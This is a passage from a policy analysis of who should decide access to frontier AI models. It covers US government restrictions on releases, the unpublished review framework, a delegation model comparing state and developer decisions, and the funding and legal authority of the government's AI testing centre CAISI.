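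Neither side gave much of a reason for the restriction. OpenAI said that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability, and the government's threshold was not due until August. OpenAI also said that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, which is a reason for some caution. But it said it complied because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, which is a reason to cooperate with the government but doesn't explain why 20 customers were safer than 200. The White House said only that it was continuing to work with AI companies.

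Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got the model: "No law. No process. No oversight." On 8 July, the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. A customer left off the list would have had 12 days to find out, prepare a complaint and get a ruling. When a restriction is this short, an appeal comes too late to help, so applicants depend on criteria set before it starts.

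### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 had called for (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that organisations don't all scan the same code, and to check that the flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department run it with companies that volunteer. In its announcement (2026), the White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but did not mention partner lists or approving access to models.

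Three days later CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews reprinted the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One source said that Gold Eagle would decide which partners could join each new release. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need Washington's consent for their partner lists. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and told CNBC, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

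The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* treated the change as established, and Quartz reported it at length, but both rely on CNBC and add no independent evidence. Quartz also wrongly described Fable 5 as still restricted. The order's text, in the Federal Register, partly supports each side. Section 2(d) gives the clearinghouse work on vulnerabilities but no role in choosing partners. Section 3(b)(iii), however, lets developers and the government select trusted partners together, so officials who wanted a say in the lists could cite that section. CNBC's source may have merged two separate plans.

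The official's denial is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had narrowed at the government's request only three weeks earlier. By October, Anthropic was openly reviewing every application for its highest tier with the government. Officials therefore take part in some admissions, though this doesn't establish that Gold Eagle is involved or that the government makes the final decision.

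If an excluded company asks why it had no access to Sol, OpenAI can refer to the government's request, while the White House's official answer is that companies decide.

### The August framework

The framework that officials finished on 1 August could have cleared this up, but the White House kept it private and went through it with selected companies three days later. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present and reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

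Most of what has leaked concerns the government's review of a model before release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a developer's staff would have limited access to their own model during the 30 days. The model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the test results more relevant to the public, but the review then starts after the developer has spent most of the money and set a launch date.

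Various officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. This may bring in more expertise, but it makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If five offices comment on a model and a sixth relays the answer, each can truthfully say that the decision was not its own. Bovens, borrowing a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls this the problem of many hands.

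Open models fall outside the framework, so their developers avoid a review. Some would rather be included, because they fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. They can't easily prepare for that, since they have not seen the document.

The choice of trusted partners is even less clear. In June, Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* noted that nobody had yet developed the selection criteria. After the August meetings, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was still unclear which partners would get early access and whether foreign governments could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described the confusion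 about it outside the administration. Section 2(c) of the order sensibly tells the cyber-defence agency CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it does not explain how they could become trusted partners.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and that the August preview had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and by early December there was no sign of its release.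 If VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, the public doesn't know how many such decisions officials have made or why.

### How the government does on the tests

The federal programme that vets people who handle dangerous pathogens is a useful comparison because it too is American, concerns security and relies on secret files.

| Test | Developers' programmes | US government's AI practice since June 2026 | US pathogen programme |
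|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes for lower tiers, vaguer at the top | None for choosing partners | Law sets most grounds for refusal |
| Reasons given | At the company's discretion | Little public explanation | Publishes yearly counts of refusals by ground |
| Appeal | New application to the same company | No known procedure | Written appeal within 180 days |
| Consequences for the licensor | Lost customers, bad publicity, government orders | Congressional questions, elections, some lawsuits | Congress, inspectors, courts |

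The government does worse than the companies at publishing its criteria for access decisions, even though accountability is the main argument for involving it. It could do better at making decision-makers face consequences. Voters can remove the president's party from power, and Kessler had to answer a House committee's questions about the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, although Congress can ask only about decisions it hears of.

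Courts are also a weak check. Under section 5(c) of the executive order, a company can't sue merely because officials failed to do what the order describes. The clause doesn't block a suit based on a statute or the Constitution, but the company would first need a government decision to challenge. If the White House maintains that OpenAI chose its own customers, a judge may find no government decision to review. An export-control order is a formal decision, but Congress has exempted such orders from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

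Five days after the June order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States could now stop a leading model but had not settled who should decide to do so, what evidence should trigger the decision, or how the public would know it was justified. The GPT-5.6 preview and the August framework did little to settle these questions in public.

### What the companies and their critics want

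OpenAI went along with the June restriction but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It argued the process kept the best tools from users including cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners. It said it was working with the administration on a repeatable procedure for later releases. OpenAI had also proposed its own oversight system in early June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that proposal cannot block a model.

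Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposal, calls for the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The company's chief executive made the case on 10 June, the day after Fable 5's launch, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. Anthropic's detailed framework covers biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. An agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, with procedural and judicial safeguards against too much discretion.

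Two days after Anthropic published this, the government used such a power against it in a June order. Anthropic complied and repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said the process must be statutory and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thought the order met none of those standards.

Both positions suit the companies that hold them. OpenAI sells more if nobody can delay its releases, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. A large developer can afford government testing more easily than a small one. But Anthropic kept its position after the government took two of its products offline, which is some evidence that it is sincere.

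The two companies are also arguing mostly about release. A law that let an agency block Fable 5 would not necessarily determine which hospitals could use Mythos 5 while the public waited, so Anthropic could get the law it wants and keep choosing Glasswing's members itself.

Critics of the administration disagree about how much government they want. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach. Trahan wants to put a civilian agency in charge, with decisions that people can see and question, and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to that end. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule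 the decision.

Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes the most concrete suggestion. The Commerce Department would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the line between a bug that a developer can patch and a national emergency, the notice period before an order takes effect, and a way to appeal. Congress would then write the criteria into law. For decisions to restrict a model, these rules would satisfy two of the four tests, published criteria and an appeal. Decisions to admit users would still need equivalent rules.

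### Political favouritism

The most serious objection to state control is that officials will use it to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump, offers two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but refuses the Democratic one. In the other, a president holds back one company's model and approves one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The worry crosses party lines. According to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the executive order a step in the right direction but warned that its vague criteria could let officials turn it against companies that had "any sort of conflict with the administration". Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department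 in court at the time. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) likewise argues that officials can use model reviews and export controls to discipline a company as well as to make people safer.

There is no public evidence that officials have chosen trusted partners for political reasons. Outsiders would have struggled to find such evidence, because OpenAI did not name its 20 or so customers and the White House has not published its list.

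Supporters of public licensing can reply that the problem in these examples is secret discretion, not public authority. The pathogen programme grants thousands of approvals a year, and a politician would struggle to steer many of them, because the law sets most of the grounds for refusal and rejected applicants can appeal. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it let states license films but required a censor either to approve a film promptly or to go to court and prove that the state could lawfully ban it. It is unsettled whether that constitutional rule covers AI models, but Congress could write the same procedure into a statute.

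Letting a developer choose who gets access also invites favouritism. Google was a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and is a major investor in the company. It also maintains software that billions of people use, so it had a strong claim to a place regardless of its investment. Outsiders can't tell how much the investment and the software each influenced Anthropic's decision.

The reply still leaves a difference between a biased company and a biased government. A firm that Anthropic dislikes can apply to OpenAI, but it has no alternative to a government that dislikes it if officials control every list. Published criteria only partly reduce this danger, because a rule that gives priority to organisations important for national security can justify almost any choice. Much of the protection has to come from appeals and outside review, and without them a system run by the government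 might be worse than one run by several competing companies.

Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. If the NSA published its exact benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry American intelligence most. The rules for choosing partners and, in many cases, the partners' names are much less sensitive. Anthropic, for example, announced its own launch partners in April. When officials rely on classified evidence, an inspector general or a judge with security clearance could examine it to check whether they left a company off the list because of a suspected link to a foreign intelligence service or because of a quarrel with the president.

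## When a less informed authority should leave the decision to a better informed company

A public body could pass all four tests and still make worse access decisions than a developer, because it would know less. Economists model this problem as a choice about delegation. A principal has the right to decide, and an agent knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can decide alone, ask the agent for advice, or let the agent decide, with or without limits. In access licensing, the principal is the state, acting for the public, and the agent is the developer.

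### A model of an access decision

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses a model simple enough to work through by hand. Applied to access, the model reduces the decision to one number, t, the degree of openness that would be best for the public. At t = 0, the best policy is the most restrictive one that could be right, perhaps access for a handful of vetted defenders. At t = 1, it is the most open one, perhaps a general release with safeguards. The developer knows t, but the state knows only that t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

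The developer prefers openness t + b, where b is its bias. A developer with b = 0.2 always wants access to be a fifth of the scale more open than is best for the public, for example because it earns money from each customer. It can choose openness above 1, say by publishing the weights. If the chosen openness is y, the public's loss is (y − t)², so an error of 0.4 is four times as bad as an error of 0.2.

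The numbers only illustrate the logic and don't measure any real company or government. Nobody knows b for Anthropic or t for Mythos. The model gives accountability no value of its own. If a company and an elected official would choose the same openness, the public's loss in the model is the same, though Cordelli would see a large difference.

A state that knows nothing more does best to choose the middle, 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. If it lets the developer decide, access is always 0.2 too open and the loss is b², or 0.040. The public loses about half as much when the developer decides, despite its known bias, because a small, constant error does less harm on average than guessing.

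Full delegation stops being better than an uninformed decision by the state when b² = 1/12, or b = 1/√12 ≈ 0.289. This threshold equals the uninformed state's typical error, the square root of its average squared error. If these were the only two options, the state should let the developer decide whenever the developer's bias is smaller than the state's typical error.

### Why advice is worth less than knowledge

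The state could keep the decision and ask the developer what t is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes cheap talk, in which an answer carries no penalty and nobody can check it. If the state believed every report, a developer that knew t was 0.5 would report 0.7 and get exactly what it wanted. Once the state began subtracting 0.2, the developer would add more, and exact reports would soon be uninformative.

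Vague reports can still be believable. Crawford and Sobel showed that the developer in effect reveals only which of several intervals t lies in. With b = 0.2 there can be at most two intervals, with the boundary at 0.1. If the developer reports "below 0.1", the state chooses the middle of that interval, 0.05. If it reports "above 0.1", the state chooses 0.55. A developer whose t is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which report it makes. If t is higher it prefers 0.55, and if t is lower it prefers 0.05, so it never gains by lying.

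This advice is honest but not very useful, because nine times in ten the state learns only that t is above 0.1. Its loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061, which is lower than from guessing but higher than under full delegation. Once b reaches 0.25, the state learns nothing from a single report.

Even the loss of 0.061 depends on the state and the developer reaching the best equilibrium available to them. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the state ignores the developer, the developer has no reason to say anything useful, and the loss returns to 0.083. Delegation avoids this risk.

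A neutral mediator can help a little. The mediator hears the developer's report and makes a recommendation, which the state can reject. Goltsman and colleagues found that the best mediator sometimes deliberately blurs the report. This weakens the report's effect on the state's decision, so the developer has less to gain from exaggerating. But no mediator who relies on the developer's word can reduce the loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.053 here.

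Dessein (2002) concluded in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

People in experiments don't follow this advice very closely. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had managers and workers choose among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in, and both preferred the same project in all but one. In theory, a manager who delegates should give the worker a free choice if the chance of agreement is above 70%, rule out one project if it is between 52% and 70%, and allow only one project if it is below 52%. Managers imposed tighter limits as disagreement became more likely, but whether they delegated or asked for advice was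 not clearly related to the chance of disagreement, and they often kept the decision.

The managers had some reason to, because workers almost always told the truth when the two sides' interests agreed and misled managers mainly when they did not. The messages were therefore more informative than the simplest models predicted. Developers and governments may also agree about most applicants and disagree about a few, in which case 0.061 is too pessimistic a figure for advice. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that Dessein's result need not hold when only the better informed side knows how far its interests differ from the other's. But a worker in a laboratory experiment has much less to gain from a misleading message than a company with a product to launch.

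### Delegation below a ceiling

The state can also delegate just part of the decision. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied decision makers, including regulators, who need information from someone with a stake in the decision and can't pay for it. In the version of the problem used here, the best rule lets the developer choose any level of openness up to a ceiling of 1 − b. Goltsman and colleagues later proved that no rule does better, even one that makes some decisions at random.

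With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8. When t is below 0.6, the developer chooses t + 0.2, as it would under full delegation. When t is above 0.6, the developer wants more than 0.8 but has to settle for 0.8. The state can then infer that t is between 0.6 and 1. The average of those values is 0.8, so the ceiling is also the state's best choice given that information.

Over the lower range, which has length 1 − 2b, the developer's error is always b, which adds b²(1 − 2b) to the loss. Over the rest, the error varies evenly from b too open to b too closed, which adds 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.029.

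To set this ceiling, the state needs an estimate of the developer's bias but doesn't need to know t. The estimate can be somewhat wrong. A ceiling of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.032 and one of 0.9 gives 0.031, both well below the 0.040 of full delegation. A ceiling below 0.6 is worse than no ceiling, because it too often prevents the developer from using what it knows.

The ceiling also makes it worthwhile for the state to delegate to more biased developers. Without a ceiling, the state should take over once b reaches 0.289, but with one it does better to delegate until b reaches 0.5. At that point the ceiling is 0.5 and the developer always wants at least that much, so the result is the same as if the state had decided alone.

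A ceiling could be a rule that models above some level of hacking ability may go only to verified organisations, with the developer free to choose anything narrower. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that such simple limits are best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Melumad and Shibano found that when the two sides disagree more, the best rule can exclude intermediate options. A state might then permit a small vetted programme or a general release, but nothing in between.

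### Keeping the promise to delegate

Delegation works only if the state doesn't take the decision back. Suppose officials see a developer choose 0.7. Since they know its bias is 0.2, they can work out that t is 0.5, and they will be tempted to correct the choice. The correction would help the public once. After that, the developer would anticipate the correction, and officials would learn no more from its choices than from its advice. The loss would rise from 0.040 to 0.061.

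Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, observe that in practice those who hold authority can rarely transfer it completely. For example, the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing its controls on Fable 5, so Anthropic would have reason to doubt a promise from officials to leave such decisions to the company.

A veto has similar problems. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A developer facing a veto has a reason to propose what officials will accept instead of what its information supports. This counts somewhat against letting an agency block releases case by case, but Dessein's principal has no independent information, while an agency that had tested the model could tell a bad proposal from a good one.

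### Statements the state can check

Advice works poorly in the model because the developer can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which the informed side can withhold information but can't lie.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the effect with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, but any statement must be true. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Every seller with any apples therefore gains by revealing the exact number.

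The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants more openness than the state does. Officials assume the lowest t consistent with the evidence the developer has shown. If the developer shows nothing, they choose 0. A developer whose t is 0.7 can get at most 0.7, and it gets that by proving its case in full. The state then knows t, makes the decision itself and loses nothing.

| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
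|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed state decides | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| State decides after one unverifiable report | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Developer decides freely | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Developer decides below a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| State decides after full verified disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four arrangements in the table that use the developer's knowledge, verified disclosure is the only one whose result doesn't get worse as the developer's bias grows. It also lets a public body keep the decision without its ignorance making the result worse. But it needs strong assumptions. Grossman assumed that checking a statement costs nothing, while the safeguard tests on GPT-5.6 used 700,000 processor-hours. He also assumed that buyers know the seller is informed. If officials don't know whether a developer ran a test, they can't distinguish a developer that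 hid a bad result from one that never ran the test, so they can't treat silence as proof of a bad result.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as an example. He also considered decision-makers who can take in only some of the evidence, which lets the interested party report just the most favourable items. If a developer has 1,000 test results and an official has time for 20, the official will get the 20 most reassuring ones. A sceptical official will assume that none of the others is better than the worst of those 20. This prevents the official from being fooled, but the official still doesn't know what the other 980 contain.

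Many claims can't be fully checked, but making them up still carries some risk. A developer might be fined, for example, if an inspector later finds that a statement was false. According to Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, theoretical work by Kartik shows that such penalties for lying can make advice more informative and may make relying on advice more attractive relative to delegating the decision.

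### How much a state must learn for itself

A state can also run its own tests. Let q be the share of the state's uncertainty that the tests remove, so that its average squared error falls from 1/12 to (1 − q)/12. The state then does better than a developer with full freedom if (1 − q)/12 is less than b², or equivalently if q is greater than 1 − 12b². The tests must therefore remove more than 52% of the state's uncertainty when b = 0.2, and more than 88% when b = 0.1, because a less biased developer makes smaller errors.

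These percentages refer to squared errors, so removing 52% reduces the typical error from 0.289 to 0.2, or by about 31%. Outperforming a developer that decides below the ceiling requires removing more, 65% when b = 0.2.

So far the developer has known t exactly, but real developers sometimes misjudge their models. If the developer's own tests remove only a share p of the uncertainty, full delegation loses b² + (1 − p)/12. The developer should then decide only if

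p − q > 12b².

Full delegation is better only if the company's lead over the state in knowledge is greater than twelve times its squared bias. Suppose the company has removed 90% of the uncertainty (p) and its bias (b) is 0.2. Full delegation then loses 0.048, and the state does better by deciding for itself once it has removed more than 42% of the uncertainty, even though the company may still know much more.

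This formula treats the developer's mistakes as equally likely in either direction. If the developer tends to overrate its safeguards, its average error adds to its bias. An average error of 0.05 towards openness would raise b from 0.2 to 0.25 and the loss due to bias from 0.040 to 0.063.

Whether a government should leave a licensing decision to the developer may depend on the decision. When a developer adjusts a filter, it and the public both want to stop attacks without blocking ordinary work, and the developer knows far more than the government, so the government should probably leave that decision to the developer. When the developer decides whether to admit its largest customer, its interests are likely to differ more from the public's. A government with good intelligence files may also know more about the applicant than the developer does.

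A state that has done some testing can still delegate. Suppose its tests show only whether t is above or below 0.5, which removes 75% of the uncertainty. If the state decides alone, its loss is 0.021. If it instead sets a ceiling of 0.3 for the lower half or 0.8 for the upper, and lets a fully informed developer with b = 0.2 choose within that ceiling, the loss is 0.019. The gain is small, but it shows that the developer's knowledge can still help a state that would do much better deciding alone than delegating fully.

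However, Moreno de Barreda (2010) showed in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that a decision maker's own information can make an expert's advice less informative. A state that increases q through better public testing might therefore learn less from the developer, and the net benefit would be smaller than the formula suggests.

Who decides can also affect what the developer tries to find out. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with the power to decide learns what it needs to make the choice it likes best, while one that has to persuade somebody else may look for information useful to both. When it does, the less informed authority does better to take advice than to delegate the decision. A developer in charge of access might study which customers would pay most, while one that needed official approval would have more reason to study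 how its safeguards fail. But in experiments described by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, workers put less effort into becoming informed when managers kept the decision or monitored them closely.

### Cautious developers and costlier mistakes

Some developers may want less openness than the public should have, because a company gets blamed for an attack by a user it approved, while few people hear about a hospital it turned away. If the developer prefers t − 0.2, the earlier model is reversed. The state should set a floor at 0.2 instead of a ceiling at 0.8, and every loss stays the same. In practice, a floor might require a developer to admit any hospital or water company that meets published conditions.

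A state that doesn't know which way a developer leans can impose both limits. The floor doesn't affect a developer that is too open, because it never wants less than 0.2, and the cap doesn't affect one that is too cautious, because it never wants more than 0.8. The loss is 0.029 in either case. Disclosure is less robust to this uncertainty, because officials interpret silence by working out what the developer would want to hide, and they can't do that without knowing which way it leans.

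Under the squared loss, too much openness is also no worse than too much caution. For a capability that could shut down a power grid, that is probably wrong. Suppose an error on the open side is four times as bad as an equal error on the cautious side. An uninformed state would then choose 1/3 instead of 1/2, with a loss of 0.148. A developer with b = 0.2 and complete freedom would cause a loss of 0.160, so even an uninformed state should decide for itself rather than allow that freedom. The best ceiling falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and gives a loss of 0.096, still well below the 0.148 from the state deciding alone. Making errors on the open side worse therefore weakens the case for full delegation much more than the case for delegation within limits.

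### When the state is biased too

The model has so far assumed that the state wants exactly what is best for the public. Real officials may favour their friends, or refuse access because they too get more blame for an attack than for a missed repair. They may also like being in charge. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) analyses organisations whose members enjoy making decisions, and finds that uninformed superiors may then fail to delegate.

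If the state's choices are off by g in either direction, its loss becomes

(1 − q)/12 + g².

With g = 0.2, even a fully informed state loses 0.040, so better tests can at most bring it level with a fully informed developer that has b = 0.2 and complete freedom. With g = 0.1, the state can do better than that developer, but only if it removes more than 64% of its uncertainty, compared with 52% when g = 0. Once the developer's own uncertainty is included, the developer should decide if p − q is greater than 12(b² − g²). A state that knows less than the developer and is at least as biased should therefore leave the decision to the developer.

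A state's own bias also affects the limits it sets. Suppose an uninformed state wants access to be 0.2 less open than is best for the public. Facing a developer with b = 0.2, it would set the ceiling at 0.4, where an unbiased state would set it at 0.8. The public's loss would be 0.083, about the same as if an unbiased state had guessed, and about twice the 0.040 loss from letting the developer choose freely. A state that shared the developer's bias, perhaps because it wanted its companies to win foreign markets, would see no reason to set a ceiling, and the loss would be 0.040.

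## What it takes to build technical capacity in government

A state depends less on a developer's knowledge if it can test models itself. This requires money and computing power, staff who can run the tests, legal authority, and independence from political direction. None of these makes up for the lack of another. Good engineers can't restrict a model if their agency has no legal authority to do so, and an agency with strong powers but no engineers has to rely on what the developer tells it. Both the engineers and the powers are worth much less if politicians can rewrite the agency's findings.

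### CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

None of the three main public bodies has all four.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Under a third of UK AISI's staff, no permanent director since July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom test models |
| Money | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, including a loan | £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million | €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 |
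| Legal authority | None of its own, works by voluntary agreement | None of its own, works by voluntary agreement | Binding powers under the EU's AI Act |
| Independence | Staff report informally to the White House | Part of a ministry, but publishes many of its results | Part of the European Commission |

In July, Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put it at about eight times. Both are roughly right, but they count different money. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the Associated Press counted only that. Transformer added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless something has replaced it, CAISI has had less to spend since October.

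UK AISI can't block a model either, but officials listen to it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its influence depends on ministers' goodwill, which they could withdraw without changing any law.

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers, but its staff also coordinate national regulators, write guidance and promote European AI, so its headcount is a poor measure of how many can attack a model's safeguards. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for contractors to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Contractors can supply skills quickly, but the Commission still needs people who can judge their work. The Office also has no separate legal protection from the Commission, which is a political body with trade and industrial interests.

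### How the administration sidelined CAISI

CAISI's problems in 2026 came mainly from the administration's decisions and the centre's lack of legal authority, not from its engineers' ability. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reported that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The centre kept testing models, but it had only a minor role in that month's decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and neither the government nor the companies were legally required to listen to it.

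The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In August members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped, but by November CAISI had neither resumed publishing nor found a permanent director.

The main change since July has been in who supervises the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials described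 a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might now alter or mute findings the industry disliked. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. UK AISI has gained from being close to the prime minister, and CAISI officials who work near Cairncross are harder to overlook than they would be in another department.

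UK AISI publishes a good deal of what it finds, including an embarrassing account of its own agents attacking real targets, so a minister who softened a finding would run some risk of exposure. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has interfered. Testers can be independent without making the final decision. A president may allow a model that the testers consider risky, provided their assessment reaches the president unedited and someone outside the White House can read it later.

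### What CAISI's assigned work would cost

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI seventeen tasks, ranging from national security tests to voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need up to $84 million a year to do all of the plan's work on preparing for advanced AI. It estimated that a limited version that ran basic tests and did little with industry or other countries would cost $26 million.

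Most of the $84 million is for people:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run the tests and follow AI progress at home and abroad
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with companies and other countries
- $3.5 million to bring leading researchers into government.

IFP assumes each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so these four items would pay for roughly 150 people. The rest covers managers and support staff, contractors, other overheads and computing. IFP sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million.

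CAISI's entire computing budget would pay for only five or six searches a year on the scale of OpenAI's 700,000-hour search for bypasses of GPT-5.6. That search cost about $1 million, assuming an A100 chip rents for $1.50 an hour.

IFP may also have underestimated the cost of building tests. It assumes a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so engineers can move to other work once the first set is ready. But GPT-6.2 Astra beat UK AISI's Zero Energy range, which took five months to build, before the institute had published a description of it. If hard tests become too easy that quickly, the engineers will have to keep building new ones instead of moving to other work. Other agencies could share some of the work, though, particularly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

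### The money and the bills

The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, including $16 million for faster testing and for assessments of Chinese models. This is close to IFP's limited version, but officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview came out. Congress had not settled the year's funding in November. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December.

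Two proposals in Congress would set a longer-term funding figure for CAISI. Both mainly concern authorisation, which permits spending up to a set amount. CAISI gets the money only if Congress also appropriates it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the smaller of the two and would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources pointed to another obstacle, a procedural rule under which the appropriations committee had set a $20 million ceiling. In mid-November, the American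 Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), showed no action since the committee's vote.

The bill would fix some of CAISI's problems. It would establish the centre in law, include its director in any White House process on AI policy, and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and decide whether to publish them. A future administration could not quietly abolish the centre until the law expired after five years. But the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and the bill would not stop a president from having a director removed after four days, as happened to Collin Burns.

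It would also leave CAISI unable to license anything, because the director would have no power to make or enforce rules. No federal, state or local government could regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer had given the centre. On a plain reading, if a developer's own data convinced CAISI that a model was too dangerous for general sale, the Commerce Department could not rely on that data to restrict it. The clause gives companies a reason to be frank with CAISI, but it also prevents governments from using what companies disclose to decide who gets access.

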